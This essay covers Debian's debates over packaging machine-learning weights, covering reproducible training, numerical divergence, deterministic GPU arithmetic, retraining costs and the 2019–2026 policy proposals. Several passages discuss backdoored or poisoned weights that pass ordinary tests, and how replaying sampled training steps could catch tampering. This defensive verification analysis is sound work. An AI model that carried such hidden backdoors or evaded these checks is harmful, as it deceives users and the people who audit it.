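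On 10 May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of testing, the staging area for the next release, if the rebuild doesn't match. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, more than 98% of builds match on every type of processor. In a follow-up, Gevers said that maintainers could request exceptions, and that the check uses recorded details of the original build environment to recreate the binaries Debian ships.

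A package can meet the new rule without anyone retraining its model. Debian's rnnoise package, for example, compiles C files that already contain the weights, so a second build can match the first. A package that trained its network during the build would be much harder to reproduce. If anything, the rule encourages maintainers to ship finished weights.

### Three standards for a rebuilt model

Someone who retrains the digit reader could compare the result with the author's weights file by any of these standards:

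- **Identical bits:** the two files are the same to the last bit.
- **Numerically close weights:** each of the 25,450 numbers in the new file lies within a small tolerance of its counterpart.
- **Similar performance:** the new network reads about as many test digits correctly, perhaps 96.8% instead of 96.9%, whatever its weights look like.

Rebuilding the weights bit for bit is the best evidence that they came from the published data and code. Similar performance is much weaker evidence, because a network with a backdoor can do as well on ordinary tests as a clean one. A company could publish clean data but ship weights trained on that data plus 250 poisoned documents, and those weights could still match a clean rebuild on the tests.

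A test that requires close weights can reject a rebuilt model that gives the same scores as the original. For example, two of the digit reader's 32 intermediate units can be swapped by exchanging two rows of A, two entries of a and two columns of B. The scores stay the same for every image, but 1,590 of the 25,450 numbers move, and most of the moved numbers that weren't zero probably no longer match their counterparts. The units can be arranged in 32 factorial ways, about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and nothing makes a run with a different seed end up with the author's arrangement. Comparing weights therefore makes sense only for runs that start from the same numbers and stay close together.

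*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) suggests that developers who can't reproduce a model bit for bit should declare a "reproducibility budget", a numerical tolerance and the statistical test they will use to certify that a rebuild falls within it. Declaring the budget in advance would at least stop developers from adjusting the tolerance to fit the result. It is less clear how to choose a tolerance that accepts honest reruns but rejects small malicious changes.

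Debian developers discussed the standards in 2019, after Zhou circulated a draft policy on models. Andy Simpkins argued that unless Debian could get the same results from the same data, it couldn't verify what the model was trained on and shouldn't classify it as free. Zhou called this "a bit cruel to upstream". Zhou's default standard was numerical reproducibility, but Zhou also accepted a locally trained model with similar accuracy, because identical results are not always achievable.

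Hartman argued instead that Debian could be confident the model was free if it had done the training itself. Debian would then not need to compare its weights with upstream's. It doesn't normally check that its compiled programs match upstream's binaries, so it could publish the weights from its own training run and let others check those. Users would get a slightly different digit reader from the one its author tested, so the maintainer would have to make sure it still worked.

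### Why two training runs diverge

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. Around 100 million, the nearest values it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Both lines contain the same three numbers, and in exact arithmetic both equal 1.

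Training consists largely of long sums. To update one weight of the digit reader, the training program adds up the contributions of 100 images. An ordinary processor may add them from first to last, while a GPU splits the sum into parts, adds them up at the same time and then combines the subtotals. Some GPU routines add each subtotal as soon as it is ready, so two runs on the same card can differ.

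The number of GPUs matters too, because it determines where the sums are split. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divided a language model with 8 billion weights among four GPUs instead of two and changed nothing else. Some of the model's predictions changed even before training began. This happened 18 times as often in a 4-bit number format as in the usual 16-bit format, which takes more memory and time.

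Such differences start out tiny, but they can grow over the digit reader's 12,000 updates because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that two runs of the same configuration that differ only in effects this small can produce meaningfully different models. A retrained model may get some examples wrong that the earlier one got right.

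Rounding order is only part of the problem. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several other causes that they had to eliminate:

- An ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed, so writing down the seed doesn't fix the starting weights.
- Conventional data loaders change the order of the training examples when the number of machines changes.
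- Hardware can compute a × b + c with one rounding or two, and compilers choose differently on different machines.
- Apple GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia GPUs keep them by default.

A library upgrade can also replace one of the routines that add up the numbers. According to Hatta, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can repeat a training run on the same platform and release with the right settings, but doesn't generally guarantee identical bits across releases or types of GPU. Hatta therefore counts the software versions, the hardware and the random numbers actually drawn among the things that determine a model. Of these, the reviewer's list for the digit reader included only the seeds for the random numbers.

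A careful author can still make a small model reproducible. If the digit reader's training program runs on one processor core, with a fixed seed and fixed library versions, it should produce the same file every time. Hatta also cites Chen and colleagues, who exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model by recording and replaying the random choices and patching the routines whose results varied.

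### Training with reproducible arithmetic

Making large models reproducible across different hardware takes specially written software. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that fixes the order of floating-point operations. For example, a program multiplies two matrices with three nested loops, and only the innermost loop adds numbers together. RepOps runs the outer loops in parallel, in any order, but always runs the innermost loop from start to finish. This makes the GPU somewhat slower but produces the same rounding on different hardware.

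The slowdown varied with the model and the GPU. Training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps than with ordinary PyTorch on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. DistilBERT, a language model with only 66 million weights, took 312% longer on the A100 and 258% longer on the T4. Smaller models make it harder to use the GPU fully, and Arun and colleagues had also not optimised some of the operations DistilBERT uses. This version of RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU at a time, which rules out most serious training of language models.

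Gensyn removed the single-GPU limit for Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that it published in September 2026. It trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs over 27.8 days of active training. It released the dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a program that lets anyone replay a training step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple GPU and compare the result bit for bit. In its tests, this reproducible training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than training with optimised PyTorch.

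Open-1B might also have been a stronger model with more training text. It averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, while the similarly sized OLMo 2 1B, trained on ten times as much text, averaged 31.9. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the smaller amount of text partly to the cost of reproducibility.

Rhyner and colleagues found a faster method for the 4-bit format. If a sum fits within the 24 binary digits available, the computer doesn't have to round it, so the order of addition makes no difference. Products of 4-bit numbers are simple enough that this was true of 99.2% of the matrix outputs the team measured. Their software checks for it during training and uses a slower, exact method when the check fails or isn't worth attempting. They got identical training states on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, but only in tests of 200 steps. The method also doesn't help with models already trained in another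 format.

| Method | What stays identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, a training library, as reported by Rhyner and colleagues | Repeated runs on the same setup | 2% slower |
| Deterministic mode for attention, as reported in *DASH* (2026) | Repeated runs of that operation | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| RepOps in *Verde* | Training on different GPUs, one GPU at a time | 67–374% longer |
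| RepOps in Open-1B | A large run and its replay on other hardware | 5.2–6.8 times slower |
| CertiSum | AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and different numbers of GPUs | 11.8–60.5% slower on larger inputs |

Companies already want the weaker kind of determinism because a training run is hard to debug if its results change each time. *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. This doesn't help a volunteer with a different GPU, but it suggests that a large model could be rebuilt exactly with enough engineering work.

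### How much computing a rebuild takes

A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When the model computes its output, each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing the derivatives takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

A small language model with 124 million weights, trained on 10 billion tokens, needs

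6 × 124,000,000 × 10,000,000,000 ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

One GPU running at 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about 5 hours. That speed is realistic for an H100, since Donaghy and colleagues measured about the same speed for ordinary PyTorch on a machine with eight of them.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Operations | GPU-hours at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | 25,450 | 60,000 images, 20 times each | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | Almost none |
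| Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5 |
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion | 400 billion tokens | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 2,700 |
| Smaller-data version of Comma | 7 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,000 |

The estimate for Comma, the model trained on openly licensed text, is more than three years on one GPU. The estimates assume ordinary, non-reproducible software. Open-1B took about 32,000 GPU-hours to train, twelve times the estimate in the table.

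Pappacoda's slides from November 2025 give a more optimistic figure for the small model, stating that llm.c, a compact training program by Andrej Karpathy, trained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 "in 20 minutes". llm.c's own figure, as reported by Willison (2024) in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, is 90 minutes on a server with eight A100 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours, at a cost of $20. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the equivalent at 45 minutes on eight H100s, or 6 GPU-hours, which is close to the estimate of 5.

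The 20 minutes may come from *Modded-NanoGPT*, a separate project in which people compete to train a model of that quality as fast as possible. An early version took just under 20 minutes on eight H100s, using 2.67 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. Contributors have since reduced the time to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Pappacoda was therefore right that small language models are becoming cheap to train, although the figure for llm.c was wrong.

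Those records don't make rebuilding an existing model equally cheap, though. The competitors need only match a score, and they changed the design, training method and amount of data. Willison (2026) quotes a similar result from Karpathy, who surpassed the original full-sized GPT-2 on a set of tests for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. Someone who wants to reproduce OpenAI's actual weights would still have to repeat all of OpenAI's arithmetic in the same order.

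Karpathy's figures imply a price of about $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, retraining the small GPT-2 once would cost Debian around $15, and retraining Comma once would cost nearly $90,000. In *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?*, the developer packaging llama.cpp thought that even relatively trivial models would need "dozens of GPU hours", and was inclined to ask cloud providers for free credits. Without GPUs, retraining on Debian's build machines would be slow. A processor sustaining one trillion operations a second would take 86 days to retrain the small GPT-2.

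### Training with free tools

Most GPU training uses CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform for running general computations on its graphics cards. Since main packages can't use build tools from outside main, a model whose training program requires CUDA can't be rebuilt there, even if its data, code and weights are all free. The Free Software Foundation's self-hosting rule leads to the same result.

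Some training programs can run without CUDA. The README of *llm.c* describes a fast version for CUDA and a reference version of about 1,000 lines of C that runs on an ordinary processor. Debian could compile the C version with the tools it already has. PyTorch is also in main, in a build for ordinary processors, while the CUDA build is in contrib. Training on an ordinary processor avoids the licensing problem and is probably good enough for the digit reader or a noise filter like RNNoise, but language models would generally take a very long time to train this way.

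ROCm, AMD's alternative to CUDA, is largely free software, and Debian has packaged parts of it in main. This makes GPU training with free tools realistic, but AMD's cards still need firmware that Debian classifies as non-free. Gevers noted in the same announcement that only binaries built on Debian's build machines can move into testing. A maintainer therefore can't train the model at home and upload the result as a finished build, and Debian would have to put AMD cards in its build machines.

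*Rethink about who we (Debian) are in rapid dev cycle* says that one developer considered asking Debian to buy GPUs, but the plan stalled indefinitely over the non-free driver. Its author decided that users with special demands would have to look after themselves. The objection concerned hardware that had no free driver. AMD's free software weakens that objection today, though somebody would still have to pay for the cards and maintain them.

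Free tools also make it harder to reproduce the weights exactly. If upstream trained a model with CUDA and Debian retrains it with ROCm or on a CPU, the sums will round differently and the weights will diverge. Debian could then only hope for similar performance, unless upstream had used arithmetic designed to give the same results across hardware. Open-1B, the most thoroughly checkable language model, was trained with such arithmetic, but its report describes RepOps, which provides it, as "a proprietary library". If "proprietary" refers to the licence, and not just to Gensyn having written the library, Debian couldn't put RepOps in main.

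### GNU Backgammon and old training code

GNU Backgammon, or gnubg, has been in Debian since 2001. It uses neural networks to evaluate positions, and according to Pappacoda's slides, nobody worried about where the weights came from for more than 20 years. Allbery, who used to maintain the package, raised the case in April 2025 when Simon McVittie asked how many packages Zhou's proposal would affect. He suspected that no source for the weights existed anywhere, because upstream had done the training fairly manually and rarely returned to it.

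Zacchiroli had already looked into this and found more than Allbery expected. The training program was apparently available under version 3 of the GPL, and the unlicensed data was apparently available too. But the links were poorly documented, so Zacchiroli had to ask for them on the gnubg mailing list and received some only by private email.

Zacchiroli retrieved everything but couldn't run it. The first obstacle was that all of the code was in Python 2, which its developers stopped supporting in 2020. The program had gone unused for too long, and this was a bigger difficulty than licensing or computing power, since Python 2 is free software and the networks are from an era of much slower computers.

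Porting the code to Python 3 might be enough to train a new network, but probably not to recreate the old one. If the original developers decided by hand when to stop training or which positions to add, they may not have recorded those decisions. Similar performance would be a reasonable goal and is easy to test in backgammon, because the old and new networks can play several thousand games against each other. Zacchiroli thought gnubg might be able to stay in main under Zhou's proposal if someone did significant work to test its reproducibility "at least once".

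Much newer models have the same problem. In *Clarification regarding "complete training program" in ML policy draft* (2021), Gard told Debian's AI mailing list about a pretrained network from a research paper. Its licence and data were clearly free, and the researchers had published a complete training program more than five years earlier. However, the program relied on frameworks, or versions of them, that had become only partly available or hard to run. Gard got it working with some effort but expected worse cases, since academics often publish code with a paper and never touch it again.

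Gard asked whether such a program still counts as "present and complete", as the draft policy required, and whether running it in a five-year-old virtual machine would be acceptable. A virtual machine preserves the old library versions, so it is the better choice for getting identical bits. But Debian couldn't use one for an official build unless all the old software in it was also in main. Porting the program to current libraries keeps it usable but changes the rounding, and therefore the weights.

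Debian notices this kind of decay in ordinary programs because it keeps compiling them, and a package that no longer compiles gets a bug report. Nobody gets a warning when the training program for a finished weights file stops working. *Rethink about who we (Debian) are in rapid dev cycle* advises developers never to package a pure academic research project, because something better might appear before the package leaves the NEW queue. That advice seems too strict, since Gard's network had stayed useful for five years, but it would avoid a lot of broken training code.

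### Requiring that a rebuild be possible

Debian could accept finished weights without retraining the model for each package, as long as users have everything they need to retrain it. The developer packaging llama.cpp suggested a similar exception for models whose data, process, code and weights all meet the DFSG, but doubted that Debian would allow it or that it would be correct. The idea has some support in a 2019 message in which Hartman asked Debian to be consistent in what it demands of different communities, and pointed to its treatment of assets for games and web applications. Debian also spent years patching Perl's generated Configure script directly instead of regenerating it.

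Someone would have to decide what "possible" means. Anyone can retrain the digit reader, and a volunteer can afford to retrain the small GPT-2, but only an organisation with a substantial budget can retrain Comma. Hatta would begin with small models for specific fields, and thinks demanding full reproducibility of a model with a trillion weights would be meaningless for most people at 2026 prices. A rule that requires only that the materials be free would treat all these models alike, which is defensible because Debian doesn't reject ordinary programs for needing a powerful computer to compile.

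The bigger weakness is that nobody knows whether a rebuild is possible until someone tries it. On paper, gnubg had a training program and data. Zacchiroli's "at least once" test would be a sensible minimum. Before a model entered main, somebody would train it and record the hardware, the software versions and the score. If training took little compute, the maintainer could repeat the test for each Debian release and catch any failure to rebuild while the old libraries were still easy to find. Even a successful test wouldn't prove that upstream trained its weights on the published data unless the rebuilt weights matched upstream's bit for bit.

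For models too expensive for one volunteer, Hatta proposes that outside organisations retrain them and publish hashes of the results, or rebuild only samples of the training. Open-1B allows sampling because its developers published a hash for each of its 80,957 steps. At the speeds they measured, one H100 could replay a typical step in about 15 minutes. Suppose the developers had secretly added poisoned documents to 250 of the steps, and volunteers replayed 1,000 steps at random. The chance that they would miss all 250 is about

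(1 − 250/80,957)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.045

so they would have a better than 95% chance of catching the developers. If the developers had tampered with a single step, the same volunteers would have only about a 1.2% chance of finding it. Replaying steps also does nothing about poisoned documents in the published dataset, since the replay would faithfully include them.

Volunteers who get different results could use the procedure in *Verde* to settle who is right. They compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first training step on which they disagree, then find the first operation within that step on which they disagree. A referee recomputes only that operation. This works if at least one volunteer is honest and all of them use reproducible arithmetic. Upstream has to plan for such checks before training begins. Nobody can add a record of hashes to gnubg's existing weights, because the run that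 produced them is over.

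## How Debian has tried to write a rule

In May 2009, long before retraining costs became a common concern, Mathieu Blondel asked the debian-legal mailing list whether someone could release a trained model under a free licence without its training data, and whether Debian could then package it. A reply in *legal questions regarding machine learning models* (2009) said that the model could be released, because many free licences don't require source for generated data. Packaging it was harder because the DFSG do require source.

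Debian has never made that answer a rule. Zhou has tried twice, with a draft policy in 2019 and a General Resolution in 2025. Both attempts ran into problems with software that Debian already shipped.

### Leela Zero

The first long argument began in July 2018, when Luo (2018) announced in *Bug#903634* a plan to package Leela Zero, a Go engine licensed under version 3 of the GPL. The engine is modelled on AlphaGo Zero and learns without human knowledge of the game.

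Zhou (2018), in *Concerns to software freedom when packaging deep-learning based appications*, objected mainly because of the tools used for training. Nearly all researchers trained deep networks with cuDNN, a proprietary library for Nvidia cards, which Zhou thought could make training over 100 times faster than on an ordinary processor. People restricted to free software could therefore modify such a network in theory but hardly in practice, whatever its licence. Zhou asked whether a GPL-licensed network was really free and whether it belonged in contrib. Zhou also wrote that modifying a network often means fine-tuning it, a view closer to Mahinovs's 2025 argument than to Zhou's own proposal of that year.

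Ian Jackson, another developer, was more concerned about the data. Jackson held that Debian should be able to build everything in main from source, using only what is in main, and that the source of a pretrained network is its training data. If the training data is the source, Debian probably couldn't redistribute GPL-licensed weights without it.

Luo avoided the problem by leaving the weights out of the Leela Zero package. One way of getting a working network required software outside main, so Debian's *README.Debian* (2018) includes a command that writes a dummy file of about 10.4 million zeros. The engine runs with this file, but an all-zero network gives every position the same evaluation, so users have to find a useful network elsewhere. Debian's package tracker shows a new version of Leela Zero entering the testing distribution on 24 October 2026, so omitting the weights has kept the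 program in Debian.

### The draft policy and mozc

In May 2019, a package of datasets and models for two language-processing toolkits prompted Zhou (2019) to follow up with a draft policy in *Bits from /me*. The draft, later called ML-Policy, sorted models into three classes. A Free Model has a free licence and free training data. A ToxicCandy Model has a free licence, but its training data is unknown or non-free. Training on unknown or non-free data is also among the conditions for a Non-free Model.

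Hutchings (2019), in *Bits from /me*, asked whether ToxicCandy was meant to be a subset of Non-free. Zhou later explained in the thread that ToxicCandy covered a special case and that neither kind could enter main. The extra class therefore didn't affect a reviewer's decision about main, but it served as a warning to packagers, who might see an MIT licence on a weights file and not check further.

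Osamu Aoki replied that the rule would expel software people depended on, including mozc, one of the most popular programs for typing Japanese. Google publishes mozc's trained parameters under a BSD licence, but not the original training data. Aoki also described unidic-mecab, an 800-megabyte package in main that helps programs analyse Japanese text. Its parameters are under free licences, but its developers computed them from a government-funded corpus that was sold on DVDs at a high price, with restrictions on use and redistribution.

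Aoki thought it was enough that people could modify the parameters and retrain them with free tools. Debian had never asked how such data was made, just as it didn't ask what software a photographer had used for a wallpaper. In a second message, Aoki said Debian should treat models like artwork, and pointed out that people had already used a web crawler to build a bigger dictionary from unidic-mecab.

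That dictionary is good evidence that people can improve a model without its original data, but not that they can replace the model. Aoki acknowledged that retraining only mixes new knowledge into the old, and that re-creating the core dictionary from free data would take substantial government or corporate funding. Aoki didn't much like mozc either, and had worked on a rival program, Anthy, because mozc looked like something Google had dumped on the public. But Aoki thought Debian should drop such software once it had a good free alternative, as it did with the Netscape browser.

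Zhou answered that an experimental policy gave nobody the authority to remove anything, and offered two concessions. Free datasets would not have to be in main, since they could overwhelm Debian's servers, and Debian would not have to retrain a Free Model. Zhou thought retraining would achieve almost nothing and waste electricity and developers' time. Neither concession helped mozc, because both applied only to models with free data. Zhou considered renaming ToxicCandy models "SemiFree" but hesitated to admit them, fearing that main would fill with files that complied with the policy but that nobody could reproduce.

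In July, *Preparing* (Zhou 2019) split ToxicCandy further, adding a Sourceless model class for models that would cause no serious problem even if they misbehaved. Whether a model could cause serious problems is a sensible question, but it has little to do with the DFSG, which require source for harmless programs too. Zhou's 2025 resolution contains no such class.

Zhou had hoped to merge the draft into Debian's official policy, but it remained unofficial and packagers struggled to apply it. Guriev couldn't tell whether it allowed RNNoise. One rule required any package with a pretrained model to include the training program or "suggest" the package that provides it. A suggestion is the weakest link Debian can declare between packages. In March 2024 another packager asked in *ml-policy* (2024) how this rule applied to a library with the model compiled into it.

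By October 2024 Zhou wanted a project-wide decision so that the FTP Masters would not have to interpret "binary blobs case-by-case", and asked whether this required a General Resolution. One reply in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* was that a vote is a poor way to build consensus but might be an effective way to make a decision. In March 2025 Zhou advised the Deep Learning Team not to link to ML-Policy from its web page. Zhou called the document "very unofficial" and expected a vote to settle its central question soon.

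### The 2025 resolution

Zhou posted the proposal on 19 April 2025. It covers freely licensed models whose data or simulator is "private, proprietary, or inaccessible to the public", or whose author has withheld the training program. It excludes inference programs and machine-learning frameworks because the existing rules already deal with ordinary code.

Under the resolution's three-sentence operative part, these models do not comply with the DFSG, so they cannot enter main. The text leaves open whether they can enter non-free and doesn't mention contrib. If the resolution had passed, Zhou would have been ready to help the Policy editors add the result to their manual.

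The rationale that Debian published with the proposal has five parts:

- The weights alone don't allow the deeper changes that expert users want.
- The training data is the model's source code.
- Someone who trains on substitute data has made an imitation and hasn't reproduced the author's model.
- Only the original author can fix a security fault or a bias at its root, and there is no public register of security faults in models like the one for ordinary software.
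- Without the data, nobody can check its licences or study its effect on the output.

In an appendix on the proposal's implications, Zhou lists two downsides and one upside. The first downside is that almost no existing model that is useful enough could enter main, so Debian could ship most AI software only if the software downloaded its models from the internet. The second is that people might criticize Debian for being too conservative. The upside is that Debian wouldn't yet have to handle packages of 10 gigabytes or more, which could overwhelm thousands of mirrors.

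The same appendix describes what Zhou called a temporary paradox. A single programmer could write Emacs and declare it free software, but free software communities can't easily train a large model, so they would be defining a kind of free AI that they couldn't afford to create. This fairly describes language models in 2025, but it fits smaller models less well, since RNNoise's developers had already retrained theirs on public data.

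### Present or in main

Jackson supported the resolution but pointed out that "without original training data or program" is ambiguous. A quick reader could think it means that either the data or the program is enough. Jackson took it to mean that a free model needs both, which Zhou's definition of the affected models also implies.

The other ambiguity is more serious. Jackson understood the text to require that both the data and the training program be in main. Someone else could read it as requiring only that they exist somewhere, perhaps on a university's website under a non-free licence. For Opus, the first reading would mean adding 80 gigabytes of speech to Debian's archive, while the second would mean keeping a list of links. Zhou conceded in 2019 that free datasets could stay out of main, which suggests the looser reading, but the resolution doesn't include that concession. The amended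 version on Debian's vote page replaces "open source license" with "DFSG-compatible license" but keeps the ambiguous phrase.

Zhou's definition also doesn't make clear whether a reviewer should call the training data of models like Olmo proprietary. Olmo's data is neither private nor inaccessible, but not all of it is free.

Jackson wanted wording that the FTP Masters could enforce without guessing, and asked whether the appendices were part of what developers would vote on. The appendices contained nearly all of the reasoning, and the proposal linked to files in a repository that someone could later edit, so Jackson suggested linking to one fixed version.

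### Glaser's counter-proposal

Thorsten Glaser proposed a stricter rule than Zhou's. Asked how the two differed, Glaser described the counter-proposal as mostly "a hard anti-AI stance", with some exceptions, that required full sources and full attribution. The third version, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models (v3)* (Glaser, 2025), sets separate conditions for each area of the archive.

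Some conditions apply to every area of the Debian archive, including non-free. The developer must have obtained and used all the training works lawfully and followed their licences. The package's copyright file must reproduce the copyright notices of all training inputs, except inputs that Debian already packages separately. This would be easy for the digit reader if its author owned all the scans, but for a model trained on the Common Pile, somebody would have to gather notices from eight terabytes of documents.

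A model in main needs training data that is free, available and open to audit, and all its training software must also be in main. Debian must either train the model while building the package or be able to reproduce the same model in a separate rebuild. Contrib is for models that meet these conditions but need something outside main to run, such as a hardware driver. Glaser explained at LWN that a model trained on non-free data could go only into non-free.

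Glaser accepted a rebuilt model whose bits differed from the original's, as long as it was "effectively identical", with no functional changes "as determined by experts in the field". Glaser compared this to two encodings of one processor instruction, which do exactly the same thing. Taken literally, this standard would allow a digit reader with two of its intermediate units swapped, because the scores stay the same, but not one retrained with a different random seed if the scans it misread differed even slightly from those the original misread. Most honest retraining would therefore fail, unless the experts were more lenient than Glaser's comparison implies.

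To see the differences, suppose a developer uploads a speech synthesiser with 20 megabytes of MIT-licensed weights, trained on 30 gigabytes of recordings by 2,000 volunteers.

| Training materials | Zhou's text | Jackson's reading of it | Glaser's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recordings and training program, on the author's website | Not barred | Barred from main | Probably barred from main until Debian can supply both |
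| The same recordings and program, packaged in main | Not barred | Not barred | Main, with all 2,000 speakers' notices and a matching rebuild |
| Free recordings, but a training program that needs CUDA | Not barred | Barred from main | Apparently non-free |
| Private recordings, used with the speakers' permission | Barred from main; non-free undecided | Barred from main; non-free undecided | Non-free, with the notices |
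| Audiobooks used in breach of their licence | Barred from main; non-free undecided | Barred from main; non-free undecided | Not allowed anywhere |

As Jackson reads them, Zhou's and Glaser's proposals are about equally strict in requiring free data. Glaser's is much stricter about the non-free section, where Debian normally requires only permission to redistribute a file.

Glaser's text also covered works made with a model. Any work resulting from generative use could be "at most as free as the model itself", so a program written with help from a non-free model could not enter main. This clause depends on the claim that a generative model's output derives from its training data, as decompressed files derive from an archive. Simon Josefsson, who seconded the text, questioned the related claim that models are derivative works of their data. Glaser replied that researchers had extracted recognisable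 training text from ChatGPT. The extraction shows that a model can contain copies of some of its training data, but not that all of its output derives from that data.

The third version includes two transitional rules. Bugs resulting from the vote would not delay the next Debian release, and a package whose "very same model" was already in the 2023 release, bookworm, would get four extra years. A maintainer who updated the model would apparently lose those years, which could discourage updates. The first version, Glaser's April draft, had no grace period. It barred models from non-free-firmware, but Glaser later dropped that clause.

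### The practical objections

Simon McVittie asked how many models already in main matched Zhou's definition. He pointed out that people who propose a change to Debian's technical policy usually have to estimate how many packages it would give release-critical bugs, which are serious enough to keep a package out of a release. He argued that a vote to change what Debian considers free should come with the same kind of estimate, but nobody had one.

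The timing made this worse because Debian had frozen most changes to finish trixie, the product of about two years of work. If the resolution took effect at once, developers might have to remove packages from trixie along with everything that depended on them. McVittie asked whether the resolution could apply only from the next release, forky, or whether some team could mark the bugs as ignorable for trixie. In 2004 and 2008, Debian had needed further votes before it could publish releases that broke its own free software rules.

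Allbery, who thought a model trained on non-free data was non-free by definition, found these objections persuasive. Debian's main archive appeared to contain plenty of such models already. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), Allbery wrote that Debian had "defaulted to accepting stuff that claims to be under DFSG licenses", as Allbery had done with GNU Backgammon. Zhou's proposal would therefore change Debian's practice, even if it only restated the principle. Allbery didn't know how to vote, and wanted a list of affected packages and some idea of what to do with them. Allbery would also have preferred to hold the vote shortly after the release.

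Zacchiroli expected the proposal to win and worried that many maintainers would then patch their programs to download a model on first use, and that others would give up on their packages. A participant in the same thread objected that such downloads would spoil one of Debian's main advantages, which is that people can copy a full mirror to a place with no internet connection and still find most of what they need. A model on someone else's website isn't on the mirror, and it may have moved by the time a user of an older release looks for it.

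That participant would have been happy with models in another section of the archive, but doubted that maintainers would bother to package them there. Packages in main can't even recommend packages outside it, so downloading a model is smoother for users than installing a separate package from non-free. Zhou's expectation that users wouldn't mind therefore seems too optimistic, at least for users who work offline.

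Zacchiroli also argued that keeping models out of main wouldn't protect users, who would get the same files anyway, and that it would worsen security and make more work for maintainers. Allbery replied that these were arguments for merging all of non-free into main. Many people had needed Nvidia's proprietary drivers just to use their computers, but Debian still hadn't called the drivers free. If models were too useful to leave out, Allbery would expect Debian to handle them through something like non-free-firmware.

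This seems the most promising idea in the thread. Debian could distribute models to offline users without claiming to have their source, and users could choose whether to enable the section. Allbery meant it for models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI but not the DFSG, so someone would still have to decide what to do about models whose training data is completely secret. No one turned the suggestion into a ballot option.

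### Withdrawal

On 8 May 2025, less than three weeks after the discussion period opened, Zhou withdrew the resolution. Zhou (2025), in *withdrawing Proposal A*, wrote that the project was "underprepared" and that a result would be less convincing without real alternatives on the ballot. People with other views had not had enough time to write them up, although Zhou had warned them well in advance. The withdrawal was conditional, in case a rival text suddenly found enough seconds. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, then formally withdrew a competing option, which also lacked enough seconds, mainly to make an accidental vote less likely.

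Allbery thought withdrawing was the right decision and blamed nobody, since people often don't engage with a question until someone proposes a vote on it. Zhou replied that there was "not a single trace" of giving up.

Zhou planned two pieces of work before trying again. One was to demonstrate, on a Raspberry Pi, how to plant a backdoor in a small network using only a framework and a dataset from main. Zhou wanted to see how people who considered the matrices the preferred form of modification would repair the model by editing them. The other was to search Debian's whole archive for models. A script would flag files in formats that usually hold arrays of numbers, and text files such as JSON and XML that contain more than 1,000 numbers. A volunteer would then check each flagged file.

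The search would give McVittie the missing estimate, but the rules Zhou sketched could miss important cases. Opus and RNNoise store their weights as C source files, which are plain text, and the script would skip them unless someone added C to its list of formats. The oldest models may be the hardest to find because their developers often put them in whatever file suited the program.

### The 2026 vote and current practice

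On 26 February 2026 Glaser resubmitted the counter-proposal during a debate about whether Debian contributors could use AI tools. Glaser had little time to work on it, and suggested either working with Thomas Goirand, who wanted milder rules for non-free, or offering voters two versions. Glaser had written the rule for shipped models, but its clause on generated works also covered any program whose developers had used a non-free model, which by 2026 included software Debian can't do without. One reply in the thread said the clause would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and the LLVM compiler tools.

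The debate led to the August 2026 vote, which had eight options, all about how people contribute to Debian. Even the strictest, a ban on contributions written with language models, exempted "AI-related software". According to Debian's results, the winning option beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. It leaves existing policies on licensing and software freedom in force and takes no position on whether AI output derives from copyrighted works. The vote settles nothing about shipped weights, but it leaves Glaser's clause on generated works without the project's support.

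Christian Kastner, Timo Röhling and Matthias Urlichs seconded the winning option, and had seconded Zhou's resolution the year before. They evidently saw no contradiction between letting contributors use AI tools and refusing to call a model free when its source is missing. The result therefore does not show that developers would now accept weights without training data.

The DFSG Team therefore reviews a model uploaded today under the general guidelines. A reviewer could cite point 2 of the DFSG to object to weights released without their training data. But Debian has accepted such weights for years, and Zhou withdrew the only resolution on the subject. The developer who uploaded the model would have good grounds to hold the team to its promise to take grey areas to the wider project first.

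Reviewers have sometimes asked where model files come from. On 18 April 2025, the day before Zhou posted the resolution, Thorsten Alteholz of the old reviewing team rejected llama.cpp and asked how to build the files in its models folder. The packager found that some came from external sources and deleted the whole folder, since only tests would have used it. This was an easy case because the program worked just as well without the files.

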